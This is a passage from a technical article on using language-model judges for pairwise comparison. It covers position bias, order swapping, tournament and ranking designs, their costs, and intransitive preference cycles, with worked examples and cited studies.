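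*PAIRBENCH* (Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2025) tested order sensitivity by having models rate the similarity of two items from 1 to 10 rather than choose between them. The items were either two images or an image and a caption. Similarity has no direction, so the score should be the same in both orders. The two scores were within one point of each other for 95% of pairs with InternVL2.5-8B, 92% with a late-2024 version of GPT-4o and 75% with LLaVA-OneVision-7B. These are old models, and the figures are weak evidence of how often a winner would change. Many pairs were nearly identical or completely unrelated, which makes them easy to score consistently, whereas a very small shift can reverse a preference between two close candidates.

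### What two orders cancel

A simple model shows why a swap helps. Take images C (the sleeping cat) and A (the cat that is awake) from the earlier example. Let d be the quality gap in C's favour, as the judge perceives it, and let b be the advantage of being shown first. Then

P(judge chooses C when C is first) = σ(d + b)

P(judge chooses C when C is second) = σ(d − b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. It turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and large positive numbers approaching 100%. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, use the same formula without b to describe how models choose between photos of products, houses, job candidates and hotels.

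With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge chooses C 82% of the time when C is first and 38% of the time when C is second. An unbiased judge would choose it 62% of the time in either order. A bias of 1 is realistic, since the accuracies in the table would imply a bias between 0.85 and 0.97 for all three judges if the preferred image always came first in HPDv3's original order and every pair had the same quality gap.

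Suppose the developer asks in both orders and the two calls are independent. The possible results are:

- C wins both times, with probability 0.82 × 0.38 = 31%.
- A wins both times, with probability 0.18 × 0.62 = 11%.
- The first image wins both times, with probability 0.82 × 0.62 = 51%.
- The second image wins both times, with probability 0.18 × 0.38 = 7%.

The last two are conflicts, and together they make up about 58% of cases. Where the orders agree, C wins 0.31 / 0.42, or about 73% of the time. The bias has disappeared from this figure. The odds of choosing C are e^(d + b) in one order and e^(d − b) in the other, and the odds that both verdicts favour C rather than A are the product of the two:

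e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

With d = 0.5, these odds are 2.7 to 1 for any b, so a biased judge that gives the same answer twice is right as often as an unbiased judge that does. A larger b makes the two answers agree less often.

A conflict by itself doesn't prove that the judge has a position bias. In this model, an unbiased judge with the same d would contradict itself on 47% of pairs because each answer is partly random. In the repeat test by Huang and colleagues, however, judges rarely changed an answer when the order stayed the same, so randomness can't explain most of their reversals.

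That result also casts doubt on the assumption of independent calls. At the opposite extreme, the judge always repeats its answer and misjudges a given pair by the same amount in both orders. The 82% and 38% are then shares of pairs with this quality gap. C wins in both orders on 38% of pairs, A wins in both on 18%, and whichever image is shown first wins on the remaining 44%. C now takes 67% of the agreed verdicts rather than 73%. The better image still leads, but its share depends on b, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Real judges probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

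A more serious problem arises if the advantage of coming first depends on the image. A striking image might gain more from it than a plain one. Suppose C and A are equally good (d = 0), but C gains 1.5 from being first and A gains only 0.5. The judge then chooses C with probability σ(1.5) = 82% when C is first and σ(−0.5) = 38% when A is first. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, where C was better. In general, the odds that two agreeing verdicts favor C are e^(2d + b_C − b_A), where b_C and b_A are the two images' gains from coming first. A difference between these gains therefore has the same effect as a difference in quality, and repeating the swap cannot separate the two.

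If b varies from pair to pair but is the same for both images within a pair, it still cancels. Whether this condition holds for image judges is an open question, and the list experiments by Xian and colleagues give reason to doubt it, because the bias changed with the position of the correct photo. Swapping also does not remove a preference for an irrelevant feature of the image itself, because that preference is already part of d.

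### Tie, average or discard

When the two verdicts conflict, the developer can call the pair a tie, average the judge's probabilities, or discard the pair. The choice matters a lot for a biased judge because conflicts can make up more than half of the data.

*GenArena* calls a tie when the two orders produce different winners, and each candidate gets half a point. A candidate that wins in both orders gets 1 point and its opponent gets 0. A judge that always picks the first image therefore produces only ties, which is much better than arbitrary winners. The rule also restores ties without offering them to the judge as an option, so the judge still has to pick a winner in difficult comparisons.

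But as *GenArena* acknowledges, a tie may mean that the images are almost equally good or that position bias has hidden a real difference. In the worked example, C is better by the judge's own standard, yet 58% of cases end as ties. C's average score is 0.31 + 0.58/2 = 0.60, compared with 0.62 for one vote by an unbiased judge. With b = 3, C's average would be only 0.52. The better candidate stays ahead when scores are averaged over many pairs, but a strongly biased judge makes all the candidates look much closer than they are.

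The developer can get the same average with one call per comparison by putting C first at random half of the time. C then wins (82% + 38%) / 2 = 60% of the votes. Random placement, which *EditReward* attributes to GenAI-Bench, suits a benchmark with thousands of pairs. Each verdict is still biased, though, and the developer has no second answer to compare it with.

**Averaging the probabilities** from the two orders is the pairwise version of averaging over rotations, which did better than voting on VisionQ-MCQ. In the example, C has a probability of 82% in one order and 38% in the other, so it averages 60% and wins the pair outright. As long as b is constant, this procedure picks the better image for any positive d, however large the bias. The developer can also recover the size of the gap by averaging the log-odds. In the example these are 1.5 and −0.5, and their average is 0.5, which equals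 d.

The method needs probabilities that reflect the judge's uncertainty. These are hard to get with a prompt like *GenArena*'s, which has the judge write its reasoning before it names a winner. By then the reasoning may already favour one response, so the probability of the final letter can be close to 0 or 100% even if a second run would pick the other response. The developer could instead run the judge several times in each order and use the share of runs that each response wins, though this takes more runs.

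**Discarding the pair** leaves only verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, and in the example these favour C 73% of the time. The remaining pairs aren't a random sample, because a large quality gap outweighs the bias and makes a pair more likely to be kept. Suppose half of the pairs are close (d = 0.5) and half are clear (d = 2), with b = 1 throughout. Under the independent-calls model, 42% of the close pairs and 71% of the clear ones are kept, so clear pairs grow from 50% to 63% of the sample. The judge's accuracy rises from 72% on single calls in random order to 89% on the remaining pairs. Part of that rise comes from requiring two matching answers and part from dropping more of the hard pairs, so it isn't evidence that the judge could have answered the discarded pairs correctly.

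Comparisons between judges also become less reliable, since each judge discards different pairs. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a rule that keeps only winners confirmed in both orders would retain at most 90% of pairs for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at most 35% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The pairs retained for Qwen are probably the easiest, so its accuracy on them might look excellent. A fair comparison would use the same pairs for both judges, or report each judge's coverage next to its accuracy. Huang and colleagues also describe a more lenient rule for judges that can call ties. If one order gives a winner and the other gives a tie, the rule keeps the winner. If the two orders give opposite winners, the pair remains unresolved.

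Cherep and colleagues show how discarding inconsistent pairs could distort an experiment. They asked nine models to choose between original photos and versions that an image editor had made more appealing. Each model saw both orders, and the researchers marked inconsistent pairs so that they could be dropped or analysed separately. They also tried a defence that evens out irrelevant differences, such as background and lighting, before the model chooses. After three passes, the models' choices were closer to even but depended more often on the order. The logistic model predicts this, because a smaller d gives the bias more influence. An analysis that kept only consistent pairs would therefore lose more pairs with the defence than without it. It would tend to lose those where the defence had worked best, which would make the defence look weaker than it was.

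Each of these treatments requires the developer to pay for a second call on every pair, including the many whose verdict won't change. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a study of text judges, trains a simple classifier to predict, from the judge's internal activations during the first call, whether a swap would change the preferred answer. With an accurate classifier, a developer could make the second call only for the pairs that need it, but this requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

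## From pairwise votes to a winner: counting rules and cost

The rule for turning pairwise votes into a winner also determines how many questions the judge must answer, so choosing a rule involves weighing accuracy against that number.

Take the four cat pictures again, and suppose the judge makes one mistake across the six pairs: it prefers D (no cat) to C (the matching image). The votes are then:

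- C beats A and B.
- A beats B and D.
- B beats D.
- D beats C.

### Counting wins and fitting strengths

A round robin compares every pair of candidates, which takes N(N − 1)/2 matches for N candidates. The simplest way to count the votes is Copeland's rule, which picks the candidate with the most wins. Here C and A have two wins each, and B and D have one. C wins if the developer breaks the tie using the match between C and A, but breaking it at random gives the user the wrong image half the time.

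Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, trace this rule to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the thirteenth century. They use it to choose among machine translations, judging each pair in both orders. A candidate scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, summed over all its rivals and both orders, so opposite verdicts on the same pair cancel out. *GenArena* gives half points for a conflict, which produces the same ranking on a different scale.

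The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strong each candidate is. It gives candidate i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If s_i = e^(θ_i), this becomes σ(θ_i − θ_j), the same logistic formula that described the order swap, but with no position bias. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With these strengths, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, C and A get equal strengths, three times those of B and D. C's expected wins are 0.5 against A and 0.75 against each of the others, for a total of two, the number it actually won.

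The model rates C and A equally even though C beat A, because in a complete round robin the fit depends only on win totals. Its ranking therefore always agrees with Copeland's rule, but the fit also estimates the gaps between candidates.

The statistical model becomes more useful when candidates have faced different opponents, because it counts a win against a strong opponent for more than a win against a weak one. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine language models by their jokes and fits the model to schedules that leave out some pairs. A full round robin needs 36 pairs for each prompt. Two judges' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.889 with all 36 pairs, 0.861 with 12 and 0.806 with 8, where 1 means identical rankings. But this ranking combines votes from many prompts, so pairs missing from one prompt can appear in another, which isn't possible when a developer is choosing among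 images for a single prompt.

The fit fails when a candidate wins or loses every match. If C beats all three rivals, raising its strength always makes the votes more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which ranks chess engines, avoids this by adding half of an imaginary draw against every opponent. An undefeated C would then have 3.75 points from 4.5 games, which gives a large but finite strength. The developer needs a finite estimate to know how much better C is, but not to choose which image to return.

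### Tournaments with fewer matches

A knockout eliminates the loser of each match. It needs N − 1 matches, so four images need three instead of six. With the votes above, the result depends on the draw. In two of the three possible draws, C meets A or B first and wins both that match and the final. In the third, C loses to D in the first round and A wins the final.

The running-champion method also takes N − 1 matches. The first candidate starts as champion, each new candidate challenges the champion, and the winner stays. With the same votes, C wins in only 10 of the 24 possible orders, because it has to arrive after A or B has eliminated D.

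This design suits candidates that arrive one at a time, as in Wan and colleagues' image system. If a round produces several images, they first compete in a tournament. Each match uses an even number of votes, with each image shown first in half of them. A coin toss settles ties. The process can stop early if the champion remains unbeaten for a set number of rounds. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar voting rule when a judge compares screenshots of web apps. Each pair gets four votes, two in each order, and a 2–2 split gives each side half a win.

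Pivot tournaments fall between a knockout and a round robin. The version described by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, has three steps:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best average result as pivots.
3. Compare every candidate with every pivot, skipping pairs that have already met, and return the candidate with the best average over all its matches.

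For the cat pictures, the ring might be C, A, B, D and back to C. If C becomes the only pivot, it has already been compared with A and D, so the developer needs just one more match, against B. That makes five matches, only one fewer than comparing every pair.

The method is meant for longer lists. Kwok and colleagues tested it on a set of programming and system tasks, using 20 attempts by an AI agent at each. A random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, and selecting by a full round robin raised this to 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons. With one pivot, the method reached 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons, which is 89% of the improvement for a fifth of the comparisons. With nine pivots, it reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons.

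In these matches, the judge scores both attempts from 1 to 20, and the method averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, rather than taking only the most likely one. It rescales each average to between 0 and 1 and puts the difference between the two into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each candidate a fraction of a win. A clear preference therefore counts for more than a narrow one, but because the difference can't exceed 1, a candidate can earn at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73 of a win from one match.

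Each match can also require several judgements. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, point out that the usual formula for the size of a pivot tournament with N candidates and k pivots, N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2, counts pairs rather than calls or tokens. They judge each pair four times on each of three criteria, or 12 times in total. The formula also counts some pairs twice, so with five candidates and two pivots it gives 12 pairs, although only 10 exist.

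### What tests of these designs found

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five designs while training a travel-planning agent. For each request, the agent wrote eight plans. A text judge compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the resulting ranking determined which plans the training reinforced.

The anchor design compares one plan, written without random sampling, with each of the other seven. The seeded knockout uses the anchor results to arrange the draw so that the strongest plans don't meet early. Double elimination removes a plan after two losses. A Swiss tournament eliminates no plans and pairs those with equal records for a fixed number of rounds.

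After training, two judges compared the agent's answers with reference answers on 250 test requests. The win rates leave out ties.

| Design | Pairs compared for 8 plans | Agent's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues chose the seeded knockout because it nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. It did slightly better on two of the five types of request. But the evidence for an exact ranking of the designs is weak. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about three points, so the test can't reliably separate the top three. The experiment also measures how useful a whole ranking is for training, not how often the top plan is the best one.

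Seeding can help with that second task too. Suppose C beats A 60% of the time and beats each of B and D 80% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, A beats each of B and D 73% of the time. C then wins the tournament 48% of the time if it meets A in the first round, and 52% of the time if the draw keeps them apart, because B or D sometimes eliminates A. *Efficacy of traditional sport tournament structures* reports a similar effect, where a knockout with double elimination and reasonably accurate seeding sometimes did better than a round robin.

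Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested selection itself, again on text. In one task, GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 problems that required completing a chess move legally, and GPT-5-mini compared the answers in pairs. Each match combined votes on five aspects, such as logical soundness, and GPT-5-mini judged each aspect with the answers in both orders. A single answer was right 57.3% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right on 80% of problems.

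A knockout returned a right answer on 70.0% of problems, a Swiss tournament on 70.3%, double elimination on 72.3% and a round robin on 75.7%. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the signal in the full set of comparisons. But by Landesberg's recovery measure, the knockout gained only 56% of the possible improvement over a random answer, against 81% for the round robin, which needed four times as many matches. An unlucky draw doesn't explain the gap, since the knockout scored between 68.7% and 71.3% across five random draws.

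On a second task, choosing a good chess move, the simple knockout did slightly better than Swiss and double elimination with GPT-5.2's answers and slightly worse with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These differences are about as large as those between random draws.

A tournament that costs less per assessment can also cost more overall if it picks badly. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses tournaments in a system that repeatedly revises the reward function for training an agent. Swiss and round-robin tournaments selected the same top three candidates. The running-champion format cost less per assessment, but it needed six assessments before the process stopped, compared with two for Swiss. It produced a weaker agent at a higher total cost.

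### One judge, several procedures

These experiments change the judge, the task and the number of votes together, so the effect of the counting rule is easier to see with a hypothetical judge. Suppose C beats each rival with probability 0.8, the rivals are equally good, errors are independent, and coin tosses break ties. Statisticians have studied similar cases for decades. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) compared round robins, repeated knockouts and double elimination for finding the best of four players, and *Random Knockout Tournaments* also analyses the case of one strong player and equal rivals.

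**Knockout.** C has to win two matches, so it wins the tournament with probability 0.8² = 64%.

**Running champion.** C has to win three matches if it comes first or second, two if it comes third, and one if it comes last. If the order is random, C's chance of winning overall is (0.512 + 0.512 + 0.64 + 0.8)/4 = 61.6%. Coming last gives a candidate a large advantage unrelated to its quality.

**Round robin.** C wins all three of its matches 51.2% of the time and exactly two 38.4% of the time. When C wins exactly two, the rival that beat it wins its other two matches a quarter of the time and takes first place alone. C ties for first with one rival half of the time and with two rivals a quarter of the time. Ties are broken by coin toss, so C takes first place in a third of these two-win cases. Its overall chance of winning is 0.512 + 0.384/3 = 64%.

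With four images, equally good rivals and ties broken by coin toss, the knockout and the round robin are equally likely to find C, whatever the judge's accuracy. If C beats each rival with probability p, the knockout finds it with probability p², and the round robin with probability p³ + p²(1 − p), which also equals p². The round robin's three extra matches therefore add nothing. Asking the judge again whenever two images tie for first would raise the round robin's chance of finding C to about 70%, but would require one more call in 24% of cases.

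This equality is specific to four candidates. *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* shows that a format's chance of selecting the best player depends on the number of players, the noise and how ability is distributed. With eight images and the same imaginary judge, C wins 42% of the time with a running champion, 51% with a knockout and about 65% with a round robin.

Extra votes can be more useful than extra opponents. If the judge votes three times on each match and the majority decides, the best image wins a match with probability

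0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A knockout among four images then finds C about 80% of the time. Among eight images, a knockout with 21 votes finds C 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a round robin with 28 votes.

A second vote on a match, however, does not make this judge more accurate. Both votes go to C 64% of the time and the votes split 32% of the time, so if a coin toss settles splits, C wins 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 80% of the time, the same as with one vote. Similarly, four votes are no better than three. An order swap in a knockout therefore doubles the cost and only corrects for position bias. If the judge has little bias, three votes with the order chosen at random are a better use of the money than two in opposite orders.

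### The same judge with a list

To compare these results with list selection, we need to know how often the same judge would pick C from all four images. Luce's choice rule is the standard way to extend pairwise strengths to a longer list. It gives each option a chance in proportion to its strength:

P(i chosen from the list) = s_i / (sum of the strengths of all options)

If a judge picks each option with probability proportional to its strength, the two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. *Prism-1* (2026) notes that the same rule underlies the Plackett–Luce model of complete rankings. If option C has an 80% chance of beating each of three rivals, it is four times as strong as each, so under this rule the judge picks it from the list of four with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57%.

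The developer can also repeat the list question and return the image with the most votes. With three questions, C gets at least two votes 60.6% of the time. Another 21.0% of the time, C and two rivals get one vote each, and C wins a third of those ties, which brings its total to 68%. The table also gives the results for five and nine questions.

| Procedure for four images | Calls | Candidates read | Chance of finding C |
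|---|---|---|---|
| One list question | 1 | 4 | 57% |
| Running champion | 3 | 6 | 62% |
| Knockout | 3 | 6 | 64% |
| Round robin | 6 | 12 | 64% |
| Three list questions | 3 | 12 | 68% |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 9 | 18 | 80% |
| Five list questions | 5 | 20 | 77% |
| Nine list questions | 9 | 36 | 89% |

The judge perceives the images identically in every row. Accuracy rises from 57% with one list question to 80% with a knockout of three votes per match entirely because the judge is asked more questions, not because it sees differences better in pairs. With nine calls each, the list is more accurate, at 89% against 80%. If the budget is the number of candidates read, the knockout is slightly more accurate, with 80% from 18 candidates against 77% from 20 for the list.

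Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that votes are independent. If the judge votes against C for the same mistaken reason every time, extra votes repeat the error, and the results in all the rows with many votes are too optimistic.

The second is Luce's rule itself, which implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites a classic counterexample by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which adding a near-duplicate of one option changes people's choices between the others. Image generators often return near-duplicates. If B and D were almost identical, a judge might treat them as one option, and C's chance on the list would be closer to 4/6 = 67% than to 57%.

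The rule fitted in *Rigel-Ladon*, discussed earlier under list length, provides a rough check. Luce's rule with equal rivals is the same formula with b = 1, but b was between 0.68 and 0.88 for the two small text models. At those values, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would be right on 60% to 65% of four-item lists. Those models lost less accuracy on longer lists than Luce's rule predicts, but an image judge with a strong position bias could easily lose more.

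### Calls, images and waiting time

The number of calls is the easiest to count, but developers pay by the token, and how long users wait depends on the number of rounds. A round is a set of calls that can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. The table gives all three measures for eight candidates.

| Procedure for eight images | Calls | Candidates read | Sequential rounds |
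|---|---|---|---|
| One list question | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| List question in all rotations | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Running champion | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Pivot tournament, one pivot | 13 | 26 | 2 |
| Knockout with order swap | 14 | 28 | 3 |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| Round robin with order swap | 56 | 112 | 1 |

A knockout with order swaps takes 14 calls, compared with 8 for all the rotations of a list question, but it shows the judge only 28 images instead of 64. If an image takes 1,000 tokens, the images alone use 28,000 tokens in the knockout and 64,000 in the rotations. Images can account for much of the cost of judging. *VisionThink* (2025) used a text-only judge to check answers about images, and reports that leaving out the images significantly reduced the cost of evaluation.

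Long written answers, however, make the rotations relatively cheaper, because the judge writes one answer per call and the rotations need fewer calls. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as a round figure, the two procedures cost the same when the judge writes 1,200 tokens per call, and the rotations are cheaper above that. The cheaper procedure can therefore depend on whether the judge answers with one letter or reasons at length.

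Text candidates have the same problem. Landesberg's round robin of four answers used 1.5 times as many calls as single-candidate scoring but, with GPT-4.1-mini, 2.4 times as many tokens, because each call contained two answers. In a simulation, leaving out two of the six pairs raised recovery from 12.3% to 14.5% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 68.6% to 73.2% in the GPT-5 pilot. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a complete round robin isn't necessarily better than a partial one.

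Guan and Du similarly estimate that a knockout of long answers, with each match judged in both orders, uses up to about four times as many input tokens as judging each answer separately on the same aspects. A knockout has one fewer match than candidates, and each match takes two calls that each contain both answers.

Waiting time can reverse the ranking again. If every call takes five seconds and the provider can run them all at once, the round robin with order swaps finishes its 56 calls in five seconds. The knockout takes 15 seconds because each round must wait for the previous one, and the running champion takes 35. A company evaluating an image generator overnight would probably care more about tokens, while an app with a user waiting might prefer the round robin even though it processes four times as many images as the knockout. Limits on simultaneous calls reduce the round robin's speed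 advantage.

Knockouts can also use groups larger than two. The judge selects the best candidate from each group, and the winners form new groups. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to choose among solutions to maths problems. With 64 candidates, a pairwise knockout needs 63 comparisons in six rounds, and the judge reads 126 candidates, counting repeats. Groups of up to 16 need five comparisons in two rounds, one for each of four groups of 16 and a final among the four winners, and the judge reads 68 candidates. Groups of four would need 21 comparisons in three rounds, with 84 candidates read.

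A single list of 64 would be simpler still, but it might not fit in the prompt. Toshniwal and colleagues found that more than 16 solutions strained the 40,960-token limit of one of their models, and high-resolution images can fill a prompt just as quickly.

Under Luce's rule, larger groups would make the best candidate less likely to win. If the best of 64 candidates is four times as strong as each rival, a pairwise knockout finds it with probability 0.8⁶ = 26%. The version with groups of 16 finds it with probability 4/19 × 4/7 = 12%, but uses five calls instead of 63. Toshniwal and colleagues saw no such loss on their maths problems, where several candidates could be correct and any of those would do.

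## When pairwise preferences form a cycle

The judge's one mistake in the last example creates a cycle. It prefers C (the matching image) to A (the cat that is awake), A to D (the blue bicycle with no cat), and D to C. A transitive judge that preferred C to A and A to D would also prefer C to D.

Suppose a developer runs a knockout with just these three images, so that one of them sits out the first match.

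- If D sits out, C beats A and then loses to D.
- If C sits out, A beats D and then loses to C.
- If A sits out, D beats C and then loses to A.

The image left out of the first comparison always wins, so the order of comparisons alone decides which image the user gets. A round robin ends in a three-way tie. Each image has one win, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength.

A sorting algorithm can skip comparing C with D once C has beaten A and A has beaten D, because C should then beat D. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that this inference fails when preferences are intransitive, as they are in a cycle, so sorting N texts takes on the order of N² comparisons rather than N log N.

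### What causes cycles

Random error alone can produce cycles. Suppose the judge perceives C as best, then A, then D, and gets each pair right with probability p, independently. The cycle above appears if it errs only on C against D, which has probability p²(1 − p). The opposite cycle appears if it errs only on the other two pairs, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p), which is 16% for p = 0.8 and 25% for pure guessing. Collecting more votes on each pair can make cycles less likely. If the majority of three votes decides each pair, the chance of a cycle for p = 0.8 falls from 16% to 9%.

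Position bias can produce a cycle even without randomness. If a judge always picks the first image, and the prompts show C before A, A before D and D before C, it will choose C over A, A over D and D over C. Repeating the prompts in the same order gives the same cycle, but judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts turns all three results into ties.

The flip rate helps tell these two causes apart. If position has no effect and the answers are independent, the two orders disagree on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that a panel of open text models reversed 55.4% of its verdicts after a swap, so independent random error can't be the whole explanation.

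A judge can also have stable preferences that form a cycle. Suppose it ranks the images on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | C | A | D |
| Sharpness | A | D | C |
| Composition | D | C | A |

If the judge prefers whichever image is better on more criteria, it prefers C to A (match and composition), A to D (match and sharpness) and D to C (sharpness and composition). Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the images won't remove this cycle. A judge can use several criteria without creating a cycle if it gives each one a fixed weight and adds up the weighted scores, because it then ranks the images by a single total. Cycles come from counting the criteria each image wins, or from weighting the criteria differently in different pairs.

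### Cycles in text judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval. This leaderboard ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. The researchers took 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare them in pairs, twice in each order. They averaged the judge's probabilities over the four calls to get a preference between 0 and 1, and counted values from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties.

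Their measure also counts violations that aren't full cycles, such as when C beats A and A beats D, but C ties with D. For GPT-4-Turbo, violations occurred on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case.

Most of these violations involved near-ties. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie band, which leaves essentially only full cycles, the rates fell to 0.25% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The low rate doesn't mean GPT-3.5-Turbo was a good judge, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also perfectly transitive. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders left most preferences close to 0.5, and Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the winner.

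Xu and colleagues also tried to separate position bias from the judge's own criteria. For 217 of the 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three similar models stayed the same on all three pairs when the answers swapped positions. Only one of those 217 had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. They conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one. However, the only evidence for another cause in this test is that single instruction, and the equivalent count ranged from 0 to 10 across five other prompts. The difference also doesn't prove that position bias caused the other 67 violations, because close answers make both order effects and violations more likely.

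Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but also less transitive. The number of instructions with stable preferences on all three pairs rose from 217 to 301, while transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria barely reduced violations, to 64. Tuning a prompt to reduce the flip rate may therefore not make cycles rarer.

Rates from other studies depend heavily on what each study counts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long written answers, counts full cycles among three answers and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to any group connected by a loop of preferences. They count a pair as a tie if its verdict flips with the order of the answers, and a tie connects the two answers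 in both directions, so one flipped pair can add several answers to a group.

Yu and colleagues then removed the verdicts that caused these loops from the training data for a smaller judge. Its rate of loops fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points, so making a judge more transitive evidently does little for its accuracy.

### Rankings against one baseline

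A fixed baseline requires few comparisons because each new model faces only one opponent, but when preferences form a cycle, the ranking depends on which opponent that is. In the cat example, comparing everything with C puts D first, because D beats C and A loses to C. With A as the baseline, C comes first, and with D as the baseline, A comes first. The anchor design that Zhang and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because it compares every plan with the same one.

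Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position. The win rates averaged over all instructions contained no full cycles, but they were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a single strength, GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. Small inconsistencies like this are enough to reorder models of similar strength, and sampling error probably also contributed.

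Their remedy was to compare all 20 models in a round robin and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's averaged preferences. This removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, and it brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. With a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means the ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on 13 of the 190 pairs of models instead of 17. The improvement is modest, and some of it may come simply from using many more comparisons. The fit averages over the individual cycles but doesn't remove them from the votes.

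### One noisy ranking or several

The Bradley–Terry model treats a cycle as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether this assumption is plausible. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items on four text tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each prompt, showed every pair in both orders, labelled the items with random letters and repeated each question.

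Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j and j beats k at least half of the time, then

P(i beats k) ≥ max(P(i beats j), P(j beats k))

For example, if C beats A 70% of the time and A beats D 80% of the time, C must beat D at least 80% of the time. Any model with one strength per item and independent noise implies this, because the gap in strength between C and D is at least as large as the gap between C and A or between A and D. The condition is much stricter than requiring no cycles. If C beats D 75% of the time, the condition fails even though there is no cycle.

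Even a judge with one ranking will sometimes violate the condition, because a limited number of votes gives only a rough estimate of each probability. To estimate the expected violation, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a rising curve that predicts each pair's result from the difference in those averages. They simulated 1,000 sets of votes from the curve. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones for all 28 combinations of model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

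In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several transitive rankings. For example, suppose the judge picks one of the three criteria in the cat table at random for each question and follows it strictly. C then beats A, A beats D, and D beats C, each two thirds of the time. Every answer comes from a transitive ranking, but the majority votes form a cycle, and asking more questions only makes that cycle clearer.

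Their statistical model gives ranking k a weight π_k, a strength θ_ik for each item i, and a probability α_k of tossing a coin instead of comparing:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

The model allows up to five rankings but can put nearly all the weight on one. The table lists the cases where it did.

| Task | Models for which one ranking sufficed |
|---|---|
| Car dilemmas | Gemma 4 31B |
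| Half-lives | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B |
| Jokes | Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| City populations | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B (nearly) |

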